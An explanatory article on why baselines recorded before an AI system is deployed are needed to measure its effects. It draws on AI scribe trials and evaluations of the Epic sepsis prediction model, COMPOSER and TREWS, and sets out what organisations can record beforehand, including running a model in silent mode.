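# Baselines recorded before AI is deployed, and how they make its real-world effects measurable

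## Why can the effects of AI not be measured without a baseline?

Hospitals, schools, companies and government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft documents, answer questions, mark essays and identify people who may need help. The effect of such a system is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Records can show what happened, but evaluators have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, because no clinic goes through the same year twice, once with the system and once without it.

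A baseline gives evaluators much of what they need to measure an AI system's effects. It records the level, trend and normal variation of outcomes and practice before the system came into use. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) asks evaluators to plan the baseline early, because teams can launch AI tools fast and alter them often, and because some tools do work that nobody did before, which leaves nothing obvious to measure. Researchers in medicine and economics have long used impact evaluation methods to study treatments and policies, but these methods are still rare in AI research. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 evaluation papers by approach. They classed 72 as benchmarking, meaning standard tests of a model on fixed tasks, and four as measuring real-world impact. They chose the papers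 for variety, so the counts are a rough guide to the field.

### One deployment, and the terms it needs

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to work as usual for two months from November 2024. The main outcome was the time a doctor spent writing each note, rather than the accuracy of the software.

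UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that documentation time fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds among doctors who had Nabla, an AI scribe. A manager who had only those doctors' records would attribute the full 41-second drop to the scribe. But documentation time also fell by 18 seconds among doctors without a scribe. Those 18 seconds estimate the secular trend, the change over time that would have occurred without the AI system.

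The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the system. The Nabla doctors started with a note time of 4 minutes 30 seconds, which would have fallen to about 4 minutes 12 seconds without the system. Compared with that counterfactual, the system reduced note time by about 23 seconds. The researchers' own statistical model gives a reduction of 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%.

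Most scribe launches rely on volunteers, which creates another difficulty because volunteers can differ from the clinicians who don't join. I.M. Matters (2025), a publication of the American College of Physicians, described a programme that 66 of 181 eligible primary care clinicians chose to join. Those who joined were more often women (72.7% against 60.9%) and had more patients on their books on average (691 against 544). Having more patients plausibly means more paperwork, with or without a scribe. If so, the number of patients is a confounder, meaning something other than the AI system that differs between the compared groups or periods and also affects the outcome. Sex would be a confounder only if it were also associated with the amount of paperwork.

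Studies with and without a comparison group can give very different estimates of AI's effect. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, covers two small studies that compared clinicians only with their own past. One found that 19 heavy users spent 28.8% less time on documentation per visit, and the other that 12 dermatologists spent 22% less per day. A larger study in the same review followed 3,442 physicians. Scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a note, and non-users in the same setting went from 5.0 to 4.7. The users' time fell by 0.2 minutes more than the non-users', which is about 4% of the users' starting time. Some of the gap between 4% and 28.8% surely comes from studying heavy users, so the missing comparison group does not explain all of it.

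### Accuracy, use and outcome

People who ask whether an AI tool "works" may mean that the model is accurate, that people use it, or that outcomes changed. An evaluator can check accuracy by comparing outputs with correct answers, and use by reading the logs. Neither check needs a counterfactual, so both can be done after launch without a baseline, which helps explain why organisations so often have figures on accuracy and use but none on outcomes. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) adds a level between use and outcomes, which is whether the tool changes what its users think, feel and do. It advises funders not to demand an impact study before a tool has passed the cheaper tests. This is sensible, because an unreliable tool that nobody uses will not raise incomes.

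A model that does well when tested alone may still not help the people who use it, though. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current assistants, but the reasons for the gap are of more lasting interest. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and users often failed to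 take up a correct suggestion. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either problem.

Use and outcome can come apart as well. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, yet the DAX group's note time did not differ significantly from the control group's. (The confidence intervals for the two scribes overlap, so this is no proof that Nabla is better.)

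In medicine, the usual measure of a model's accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that a model with a good AUROC may never improve patients' health, because a prediction helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does for the better. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis predictor before anyone had independently evaluated even its accuracy.

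### A clinic whose errors were already falling

A hypothetical clinic tracks the share of its prescriptions that contain an error. The share falls by 0.1 percentage point a month, from 10% to 7.6% over 24 months. The clinic then starts using an AI tool to check prescriptions, and the share stays at 7.6% for the next year. Whether the tool appears to have helped depends on which part of the baseline the clinic uses for comparison.

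| Comparison | Without the tool | With the tool | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two years before, against the year after | 8.8% | 7.6% | 1.2 points fewer errors |
| Last month before launch, against the year after | 7.6% | 7.6% | None |
| Old trend carried forward 12 months, against the actual rate | 6.4% | 7.6% | 1.2 points more errors |

The average is the figure most likely to appear in a press release, but if the old trend would have continued, it suggests that the software reduced errors when it increased them. The actual error rate would then be above the projected rate by 0.1 percentage point in the first month and 1.2 points in the twelfth, or 0.65 points on average. A clinic that writes 1,000 prescriptions a month would make 78 extra errors in the year, perhaps because staff stopped double-checking once the software was doing it.

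A baseline must also show how much monthly rates vary around their trend, because they never fall exactly on a line. Suppose they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2 point, each month independently of the next. The average gap of 0.65 then has a standard error (the typical size of the error that chance produces) of about 0.12, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the standard deviation is a full point, the standard error is about 0.62, and chance could easily produce the same gap. A clinic needs more than two readings from before launch to estimate this scatter, since one reading gives only the level and two give a line without showing how reliable it is.

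Even a long, steady baseline does not prove that the tool did harm here. The decline in errors has to slow at some point, since at 0.1 point a month the clinic would reach zero errors a little over six years after launch. The clinic may have fixed the easy mistakes first and run out of them just as the tool arrived. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, use a similar hypothetical case, in which outcomes improve after a launch but by less than the earlier trend implied. They want anyone who reports a before-and-after result to publish, at a minimum, the earlier trend and any change in who was served. A clinic that began taking sicker patients in the month of the launch would see more errors for reasons unrelated to the software.

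The reversal also happens with real data. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) reanalysed a trial, not involving AI, of training that encouraged midwives to offer a procedure for bringing on labour. Women had the procedure in 44.3% of cases without the training and 46.4% with it, an odds ratio of 1.11, where anything above 1 favours the training. But the procedure was also becoming more common among teams still waiting for their training, and the months with training came later in the study than the months without it. Once the analysis allowed for time, the odds ratio dropped to 0.78, which counts against the training. Neither figure was statistically significant, so the training may have done nothing.

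Trends like this are common because health services tend to develop and test a remedy when the problem is already causing alarm, which is also when everybody else starts working on it, as Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*. They call the result a rising tide. One of their cases is a Boston hospital's programme to shorten stays after surgery. Stays fell substantially, but they also fell at neighbouring hospitals without the programme, and records from the two years before the programme showed that stays were already falling at the Boston hospital and its neighbours. An organisation that buys an AI tool because it is worried about errors is probably also taking other steps to reduce them.

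### Two sources for a counterfactual

Evaluators can estimate what would have happened without AI (the counterfactual) from the same units at an earlier time, or from other units at the same time. A unit may be a person, a clinic or a whole region. Comparing a clinic with its own earlier records keeps its staff, building and neighbourhood roughly constant, but anything else that changed in the meantime could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Comparing it with other clinics over the same months helps account for changes that affected them all, though existing differences between the clinics can also distort the result.

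Researchers often use both a baseline and a comparison group. A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in a group that received the system minus the change over the same period in a group that did not, which is how the 41 seconds above became 23. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, and the best available check on that is a record of how they changed before launch. Researchers can also adjust for the baseline directly. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compares pilot clinicians with others over the same three months of 2024, adjusting for specialty, experience and each clinician's earlier figures, and reports that the pilot clinicians spent 15.9% less time on notes per appointment. This kind of adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody measured, such as eagerness to try new software.

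Records from before AI is deployed can help estimate a model's effect even before anyone has used it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses such records as a control group, with no treated group. The method assumes that patients for whom the model would raise no alert fare about as they did before, that a correct alert leaves a patient no worse off, and that a false alert leaves a patient no better off. These assumptions yield a range for the effect, which is wider for models that would raise alerts more often. The first assumption looks the weakest, since a nurse who comes to rely on alerts may watch the other patients less.

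Randomisation deals with confounders by letting chance decide who receives the system, so the groups differ only by luck, in both measured and unmeasured characteristics. A randomised comparison can therefore do without a baseline, but having one makes it more precise. Lukac and colleagues used earlier note times and burnout scores to balance their groups, and according to the UK guidance, such data reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Someone also has to arrange the randomisation before everyone has the tool, so it takes planning ahead, as recording a baseline does.

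Three designs put these ideas to work on a launch:

- In a cluster-randomised rollout, chance decides which whole groups, such as clinics or schools, receive the system.
- In a stepped-wedge rollout, every group eventually receives the system, in an order that chance decides.
- An interrupted time series, usually fitted by segmented regression, compares outcomes after a launch with the course projected from repeated measurements before it.

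### Hidden benefits, and what remains possible afterwards

An AI tool's supporters also have reason to want a baseline, because a real benefit can be missed without one. Suppose a clinic's caseload is growing, and its error rate climbs from 5.2% to 7.6% over the two years before launch, then stays at 7.6% once the tool is in use. The averages (6.4% before, 7.6% after) make the tool look harmful by 1.2 points, although the rate would have reached 8.8% on the earlier trend. A manager who had only the averages might cancel a tool that was preventing errors. A "rising tide" of general improvement can also hide a benefit. Chen and colleagues explain that when every site is improving by its own means, there is less left for any one remedy to improve, and a trial finds no difference between the sites that had it and those that did not.

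The best option for an organisation that launched without a baseline is to rebuild one from records kept for other purposes. Electronic health records, for example, log the time spent on notes whether or not anyone plans a study. In another of the cases that Chen and colleagues review, a hospital safety programme in England, researchers recruited the control hospitals afterwards and used old case notes, so being compared could not have changed how those hospitals behaved. This works only for what people recorded at the time, which rarely includes how exhausted the staff felt.

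Without a baseline, evaluators can still compare users with people who lack the tool, matched on traits such as age and specialty, but they cannot tell whether the two groups already differed in the outcome. If the tool acts on a cut-off, such as offering support to patients above a certain risk score, they can compare patients just above it with patients just below. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* also lists a form of randomisation for when everybody already has access, in which evaluators offer training or encouragement to a random half and compare the halves' outcomes. This measures the effect of extra use, but evaluators learn little from it about people who would have used the tool anyway.

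Memory is the weakest substitute for a recorded baseline. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two are not strictly comparable, because the logs covered only heavy users while the survey covered everyone, and 13.6 minutes a day adds up to more than an hour over five days. But without the logs, nobody could have estimated how much the clinicians exaggerated, if they did. Companies often lack such records. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) observe in *CIRCLE* that estimates of the return on AI investment currently come from surveys of executives. Those answers are likely to reflect what the executives expected when they bought the AI.

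## What happened when hospitals deployed sepsis predictors before testing them?

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths worldwide each year. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, and each hour of delay is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But the first signs, such as a fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients without sepsis, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning system.

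The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used sepsis predictor. Epic Systems released it in 2018 for hospitals that use its electronic health record software. Epic had 42% of the US acute care market for this software in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that gives fixed weights to facts in a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medicines, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

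Hospitals that used Epic's records could switch the model on easily because they did not have to connect a separate product. They were also under pressure to screen hospital patients for sepsis, which an international guideline strongly recommends. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, attribute the broad adoption of automated sepsis tools to that guideline, and say that health systems commonly install them without checking them on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used a second version of the Epic model, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

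### Version 1 on Michigan's patients

Hundreds of hospitals already had Epic's sepsis prediction model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

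At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, so only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

The study also compared the alerts with what doctors were already doing. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. An alert was most likely to help these patients, and staff would have had to investigate 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one. The study did not measure whether alerts changed anyone's treatment, so the 183 are patients who might have benefited.

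Results elsewhere varied. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from Michigan Medicine, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, where the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

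A member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, the diagnoses that hospitals record to get paid. The start time mattered a great deal, because an alert that comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics still counts as early if sepsis is defined as starting later than the alert.

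### A good score from the doctor's own orders

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as one of its inputs, so the order raises the patient's score, which passes the threshold at 10:15. At 10:50 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A standard accuracy test would count this as a correct prediction made 35 minutes early, although the doctor had ordered treatment 15 minutes before the score passed the threshold.

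Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the Michigan centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test that helps doctors judge how serious an infection is) before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. Half of the antibiotic orders came at least 55 minutes before that point.

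Researchers took each patient's highest score from a sepsis model up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62 and the model flagged 38%. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, the AUROC was 0.47 and the model flagged 20%. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) compares that last result to a coin toss. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* wrongly treats the AUROC of 0.87 as the share of cases the model found.

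Some of the fall occurred simply because a patient's record contains little information early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the definition of sepsis. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and medical history but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Missing information could therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's drop, and the model's use of doctors' orders plausibly explains much of the rest.

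An AUROC slightly below 0.5 may be a product of the method rather than a sign that the model ranked patients backwards. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours of admission, which left few early scores to choose from. Patients without sepsis often stayed for days, so they had many more chances to receive one high score.

### The second version

Most of what people know about the model's accuracy concerns version 1. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget. The review included 22 studies of several Epic tools, including one that predicts missed appointments, so the sepsis figure comes from only some of the studies. Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models.

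That reply is fair, because version 2, which Epic released in 2022, is a different kind of model. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and each health system can train it on its own past patients. The table shows which version each study tested. In silent mode, the model scored live patients but staff could not see the results.

| Study | Version | AUROC before patients met the definition of sepsis | AUROC before clinicians acted |
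|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | Not measured |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1, in silent mode | 0.65 to 0.84 | Lower than version 2 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, in silent mode | 0.85 to 0.94 | Mostly little change; 0.75 at the lowest |

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, where staff saw alerts from version 2 while version 1 ran hidden in the background. Version 2 did better at every site. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US, before the group had decided whether to use it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they applied to the same patients. They conclude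 that accuracy did not fall significantly when they left out predictions made after treatment began. That conclusion is a little generous, since under one definition the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order.

Version 2 is clearly the better model, but its high AUROCs overstate its performance. About 68% of the encounters in Dutta and colleagues' study were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and ranking those people below the seriously ill raises a model's AUROC a lot. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the same definition was 0.75. False alarms also remained common. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model detected 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. Version 1 had produced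 a similar burden of false alarms in Michigan while detecting only a third of cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Most of the version 2 results define sepsis in a way that counts a patient only if somebody ordered cultures and antibiotics. They therefore leave out patients whose infection nobody noticed, who would gain most from a warning. Live alerts can also prompt clinicians to place those orders, which turns flagged patients into recorded cases and makes the model look more accurate than it is. Testing in silent mode prevents this inflation but still leaves out the unnoticed infections.

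### From accuracy to patients

Studies of sepsis predictors often measure only the predictors' accuracy. Of the 11 studies in the systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three looked at what happened to patients.

The best evidence of how the Epic model affects patients comes from a randomised quality-improvement study by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues, included in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 598 adults with sepsis at one emergency department. For one group, staff saw the model's warning and the system automatically notified a pharmacist, while the other group received standard care. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent 24.1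 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Epic (2021) welcomed the result and pointed out that harmful overtreatment, such as an antibiotic overdose, had not increased.

The study came out before version 2 existed, so patients seem to have benefited from the same version that, in Michigan, predicted sepsis no better than chance before treatment began. Both findings can be true because an alert that appears just after a doctor's first order gives the doctor no new information but can still prompt a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics sooner. The study tested the warning and the pharmacist's notification together, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed. A notification triggered by the blood culture order itself might have worked as well. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics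 no sooner when the hospital used the model.

The trial was also too small to estimate the effect on deaths precisely. With about 300 patients in each group, if one in ten died, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly five percentage points in either direction.

All the other evidence on the Epic model compares patients before and after a change. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) studied a 746-bed hospital in 2018 and 2019 that first ran version 1 in the background and then showed staff the alerts. Among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, deaths fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment, the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower.

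The silent period was a strength because it gave the researchers scores for patients whom the model would have flagged before anyone saw an alert. But Dutta and colleagues object that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that a hospital paying more attention to sepsis will diagnose more mild cases. If a hospital records 100 cases and 24 of those patients die, adding 50 mild cases in which every patient survives would lower the death rate from 24% to 16% without saving any lives. Cull and colleagues, who call their study "hypothesis generating", found a drop of about that size, but nobody knows how many mild cases, if any, were added there.

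### A third fewer deaths

A preprint from May 2026, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports a much larger benefit. It compares 86,884 inpatient encounters at one health system, from 3 June 2023 to 20 August 2024, with 14,254 encounters from 21 August to 26 December 2024, when clinicians could see the Epic model's output. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier records to predict how the later patients would have fared without the alerts. The models predicted that 1.82% of the later patients would die in hospital, and 1.21% did. Long stays and antibiotic use were also lower than predicted.

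This effect looks too large for a sepsis alert. It equals a third of all inpatient deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the US, according to Kamran and colleagues. Unless sepsis was unusually deadly at this health system, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death that sepsis contributed to.

Season is another possible explanation. The earlier period covers a full year and most of a second summer, while the later one runs from late August to December 26, so it misses January and February, when hospitals tend to have many patients with serious respiratory infections. A prediction model can adjust for season, but the earlier records span little more than a year and include each autumn month only once.

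The drop in patient numbers is a bigger worry. The earlier period lasted 445 days and the later one 128, and encounters across the health system fell 43%, from about 195 a day to 111. Hospitals rarely lose that many inpatients in a season. More likely, the later data leave out some kind of encounter that the earlier data include, perhaps those at a whole hospital, or those of patients still in the hospital when the researchers extracted the records. Leaving out patients who were still in the hospital would remove many of the longest stays and some of the deaths.

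A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the alerts do nothing and the usual 195 patients a day have a death rate of 1.82%. If the 84 patients a day who disappeared from the data had a death rate of about 2.6%, the remaining 111 would have a rate of about 1.21%, the rate the preprint reports. The prediction models should remove part of this difference because they adjust for what is in the patients' records, but they can't adjust for anything the records lack. Sepsis also became less common in the later period, as one would expect if the patients were healthier on average. Without an explanation for the missing encounters, the preprint is weak evidence that the alerts saved lives.

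### COMPOSER and TREWS

Two other sepsis predictors have stronger evidence of benefit, though the studies were not randomised. COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that the University of California San Diego introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. It sends alerts to nurses and labels a case as indeterminate when the patient is too unlike those it was trained on. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

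In the later group, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. A time-series model that adjusted for season and how ill patients were predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. The death rate before launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a rise that the model predicted but that did not happen. Some rise was plausible because the months after launch were mostly winter. But the earlier winters in the data were covid winters, so a model fitted to them might have predicted too many deaths.

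There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Patients received more of the recommended sepsis care after launch (53.4% got the full set of measures, against a predicted 48.4%), and they got antibiotics sooner when a nurse responded to an alert by saying they would tell a doctor immediately. The researchers knew of no other improvement programme at the time. But deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and both departments launched together, so there was no department without the predictor to compare them with over the winter.

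Scientific American reports that about 2,000 doctors and nurses at five sites used TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. In its best-known result, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites this figure as rare evidence that AI alerts can improve survival.

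But every patient in that comparison had TREWS. It compares prompt responses with late or absent ones, so it estimates the value of acting quickly on an alert, while a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to know the effect of having it at all. The estimate could also be misleading because doctors may respond fastest to patients with textbook symptoms, who are the easiest to treat, and slowest to patients with several illnesses at once, who are more likely to die regardless of treatment. Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias and declined to average its result with COMPOSER's because the two studies measured different things.

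### What hospitals could have recorded in 2018

Version 1 of the Epic model was inaccurate, with an AUROC of 0.63, but that score doesn't show whether it helped or harmed patients, and its users still don't know. It may have sped up treatment, as it seems to have done in the randomised study. It may have led to unnecessary antibiotics and drawn nurses away from sicker patients, since so many of its alerts were false. Or it may have done very little, because staff can ignore a pop-up. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

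A hospital could have found out much more by running the model in silent mode for at least a year before anyone saw an alert. For every admission, it would have kept the scores, the time of the first antibiotics and whether the patient died, along with the number of admissions each month and how ill the patients were. Each of these would have dealt with a doubt about the studies above:

- The scores and antibiotic times would have shown how many patients the model flagged before doctors began treatment. If there were as few as in Michigan, the hospital might have dropped the plan.
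- Deaths among all admissions, or among all patients with a suspected infection on arrival, do not fall just because doctors start to diagnose milder sepsis.
- Monthly counts of admissions would have exposed a change in who was included, like the one that the preprint's figures suggest.
- Antibiotic use among patients who turned out not to have sepsis would have given a starting point for measuring harm. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study these patients.

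Even with a perfect record, one hospital could not have separated the effects of the alerts from those of a new wave of covid-19 that arrived in the same month. It would have needed the same records from hospitals that had not yet switched the model on, and there were plenty of those in 2018. The hospitals could also have randomized the order in which they switched it on, as the SCREEN trial later did with a simpler sepsis alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia.

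The hospitals would have had to work together in any case, because a plausible effect on deaths is too small for one hospital to detect. Suppose that 10% of patients with sepsis die and that an alert lowers this to 9%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 13,500 in each group, or 27,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Michigan centre, with 2,552 cases in ten and a half months, would need more than nine years to reach that total. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, and ten the size of the Michigan centre could reach the total in about a year, or somewhat longer if the trial randomised whole hospitals instead of patients.

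Hospitals that have not yet bought a sepsis predictor can still record a baseline, but perhaps not for long. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins in May 2026. In *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026), epocrates expects the clearance to make adoption cheaper because public insurance programmes can now pay for the tool's use.

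## What should be recorded before launch, and how much of it?

A baseline covers only what somebody thought to write down, so the people planning a launch have to guess what the AI system might change. Suppose a government office wants to give its caseworkers a tool that reads claims for disability benefits and recommends a decision. Before anyone uses it, the office would need records like these:

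| What to record | In the benefits office | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | How long claimants wait, and how many eligible people get paid | The office is buying the tool to improve them |
| Steps of the work | Minutes spent on each file, phone calls to claimants, decisions that a supervisor checks | They help explain why an outcome changed or stayed the same |
| Harms | Wrong refusals, including those that nobody appeals | Faster decisions may be worse ones |
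| Opportunities | The number of claims, and how complicated they are | More claims mean more errors, even if the staff are no worse |
| Existing use of AI | How many caseworkers already paste claims into a chatbot | The launch may replace one AI system with another |
| Subgroups | The same figures for claimants who need an interpreter, for example | An average can hide harm to a small group |
| Definitions | A written rule for what counts as a wrong refusal | Nobody can adjust the rule once the results are in |

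The baseline should include the steps of the work, such as how many phone calls caseworkers make, though these are easy to leave out because few people outside the office care about them. If wrong refusals rise after launch and caseworkers are making half as many calls as before, the office has a likely explanation and something to fix.

AI use before launch affects what a before-and-after comparison measures. If the tool saves ten minutes a file over working without AI, but 40% of caseworkers already save that much with a chatbot, the average time per file falls by only six minutes after launch. That figure correctly measures the gain from buying the tool, but understates how much time AI saves. An anonymous survey will probably count chatbot users more accurately than managers can, especially if the office has banned chatbots.

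Organisations often already have data, but they collected it for another purpose. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of California, where companies testing driverless cars had to report "disengagements", occasions when automated driving was switched off. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so a low count could mean good software or easy roads. The benefits office would have the same problem if it tried the tool on simple claims first and compared the error rate with last year's rate for all claims.

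Keeping a few hundred complete files from before the launch also helps. Ways of measuring and recording data change over time with or without AI, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out for medicine. With the old files, the same reviewers can judge decisions from before and after the launch by the same standard, without knowing which ones involved the tool.

### Tools that change the record

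An AI tool can also change what people record. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, describe work-up bias, an old problem with diagnostic tests. The first test's result affects who gets a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, and therefore who gets a diagnosis.

Suppose 100 patients in a hospital have a disease, and a model that alerts doctors would flag 50 of them. Before the alerts go live, doctors order the confirming test for 40% of the patients the model would flag and 40% of the others. The hospital records 40 cases, 20 of which the model would have flagged. Once doctors see the alerts, they test 90% of the flagged patients and still 40% of the others, so the hospital records 65 cases, 45 of them flagged. Recorded disease has risen by more than 60%, and the model seems to catch 69% of cases instead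 of 50%, although neither the patients nor the model has changed.

Counting the tests that doctors ordered before and after launch would reveal this. It is safer to also record an outcome that the tool can change only by changing what happens to patients, such as deaths from any cause. Schools that use AI to mark essays face a similar problem, because a rise in marks could reflect better writing or more lenient marking. A school could store essays from before the launch, mix them with later ones and have the same teachers mark them all.

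### Silent mode

van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, place silent mode, with the output hidden from staff, third of five stages, after a test on old records and before a small pilot. They reviewed 30 articles about sepsis predictors that hospitals had put into use, and only two reported an evaluation in silent mode. For a hospital, the steps would be roughly these:

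1. Engineers connect the model to the live records, so that it receives the same data at the same moment as it would in real use. A test on old records can miss delays. A nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure at 9:00 and enter it at 10:30, and a model can't use the reading until then.
2. The software stores every score, with the time, the model's version and whether the score would have triggered an alert. Nobody who treats the patients can see any of this.
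3. Staff care for patients as usual, and the hospital records what they do and when.
4. Reviewers who have not seen the scores decide which patients had the condition, using the definition that the hospital fixed in advance. They also examine some patients whom neither the staff nor the model suspected.
5. Analysts compare the scores with the reviewers' decisions. They also count how many alerts each shift would have received, and how many would have come before staff acted.

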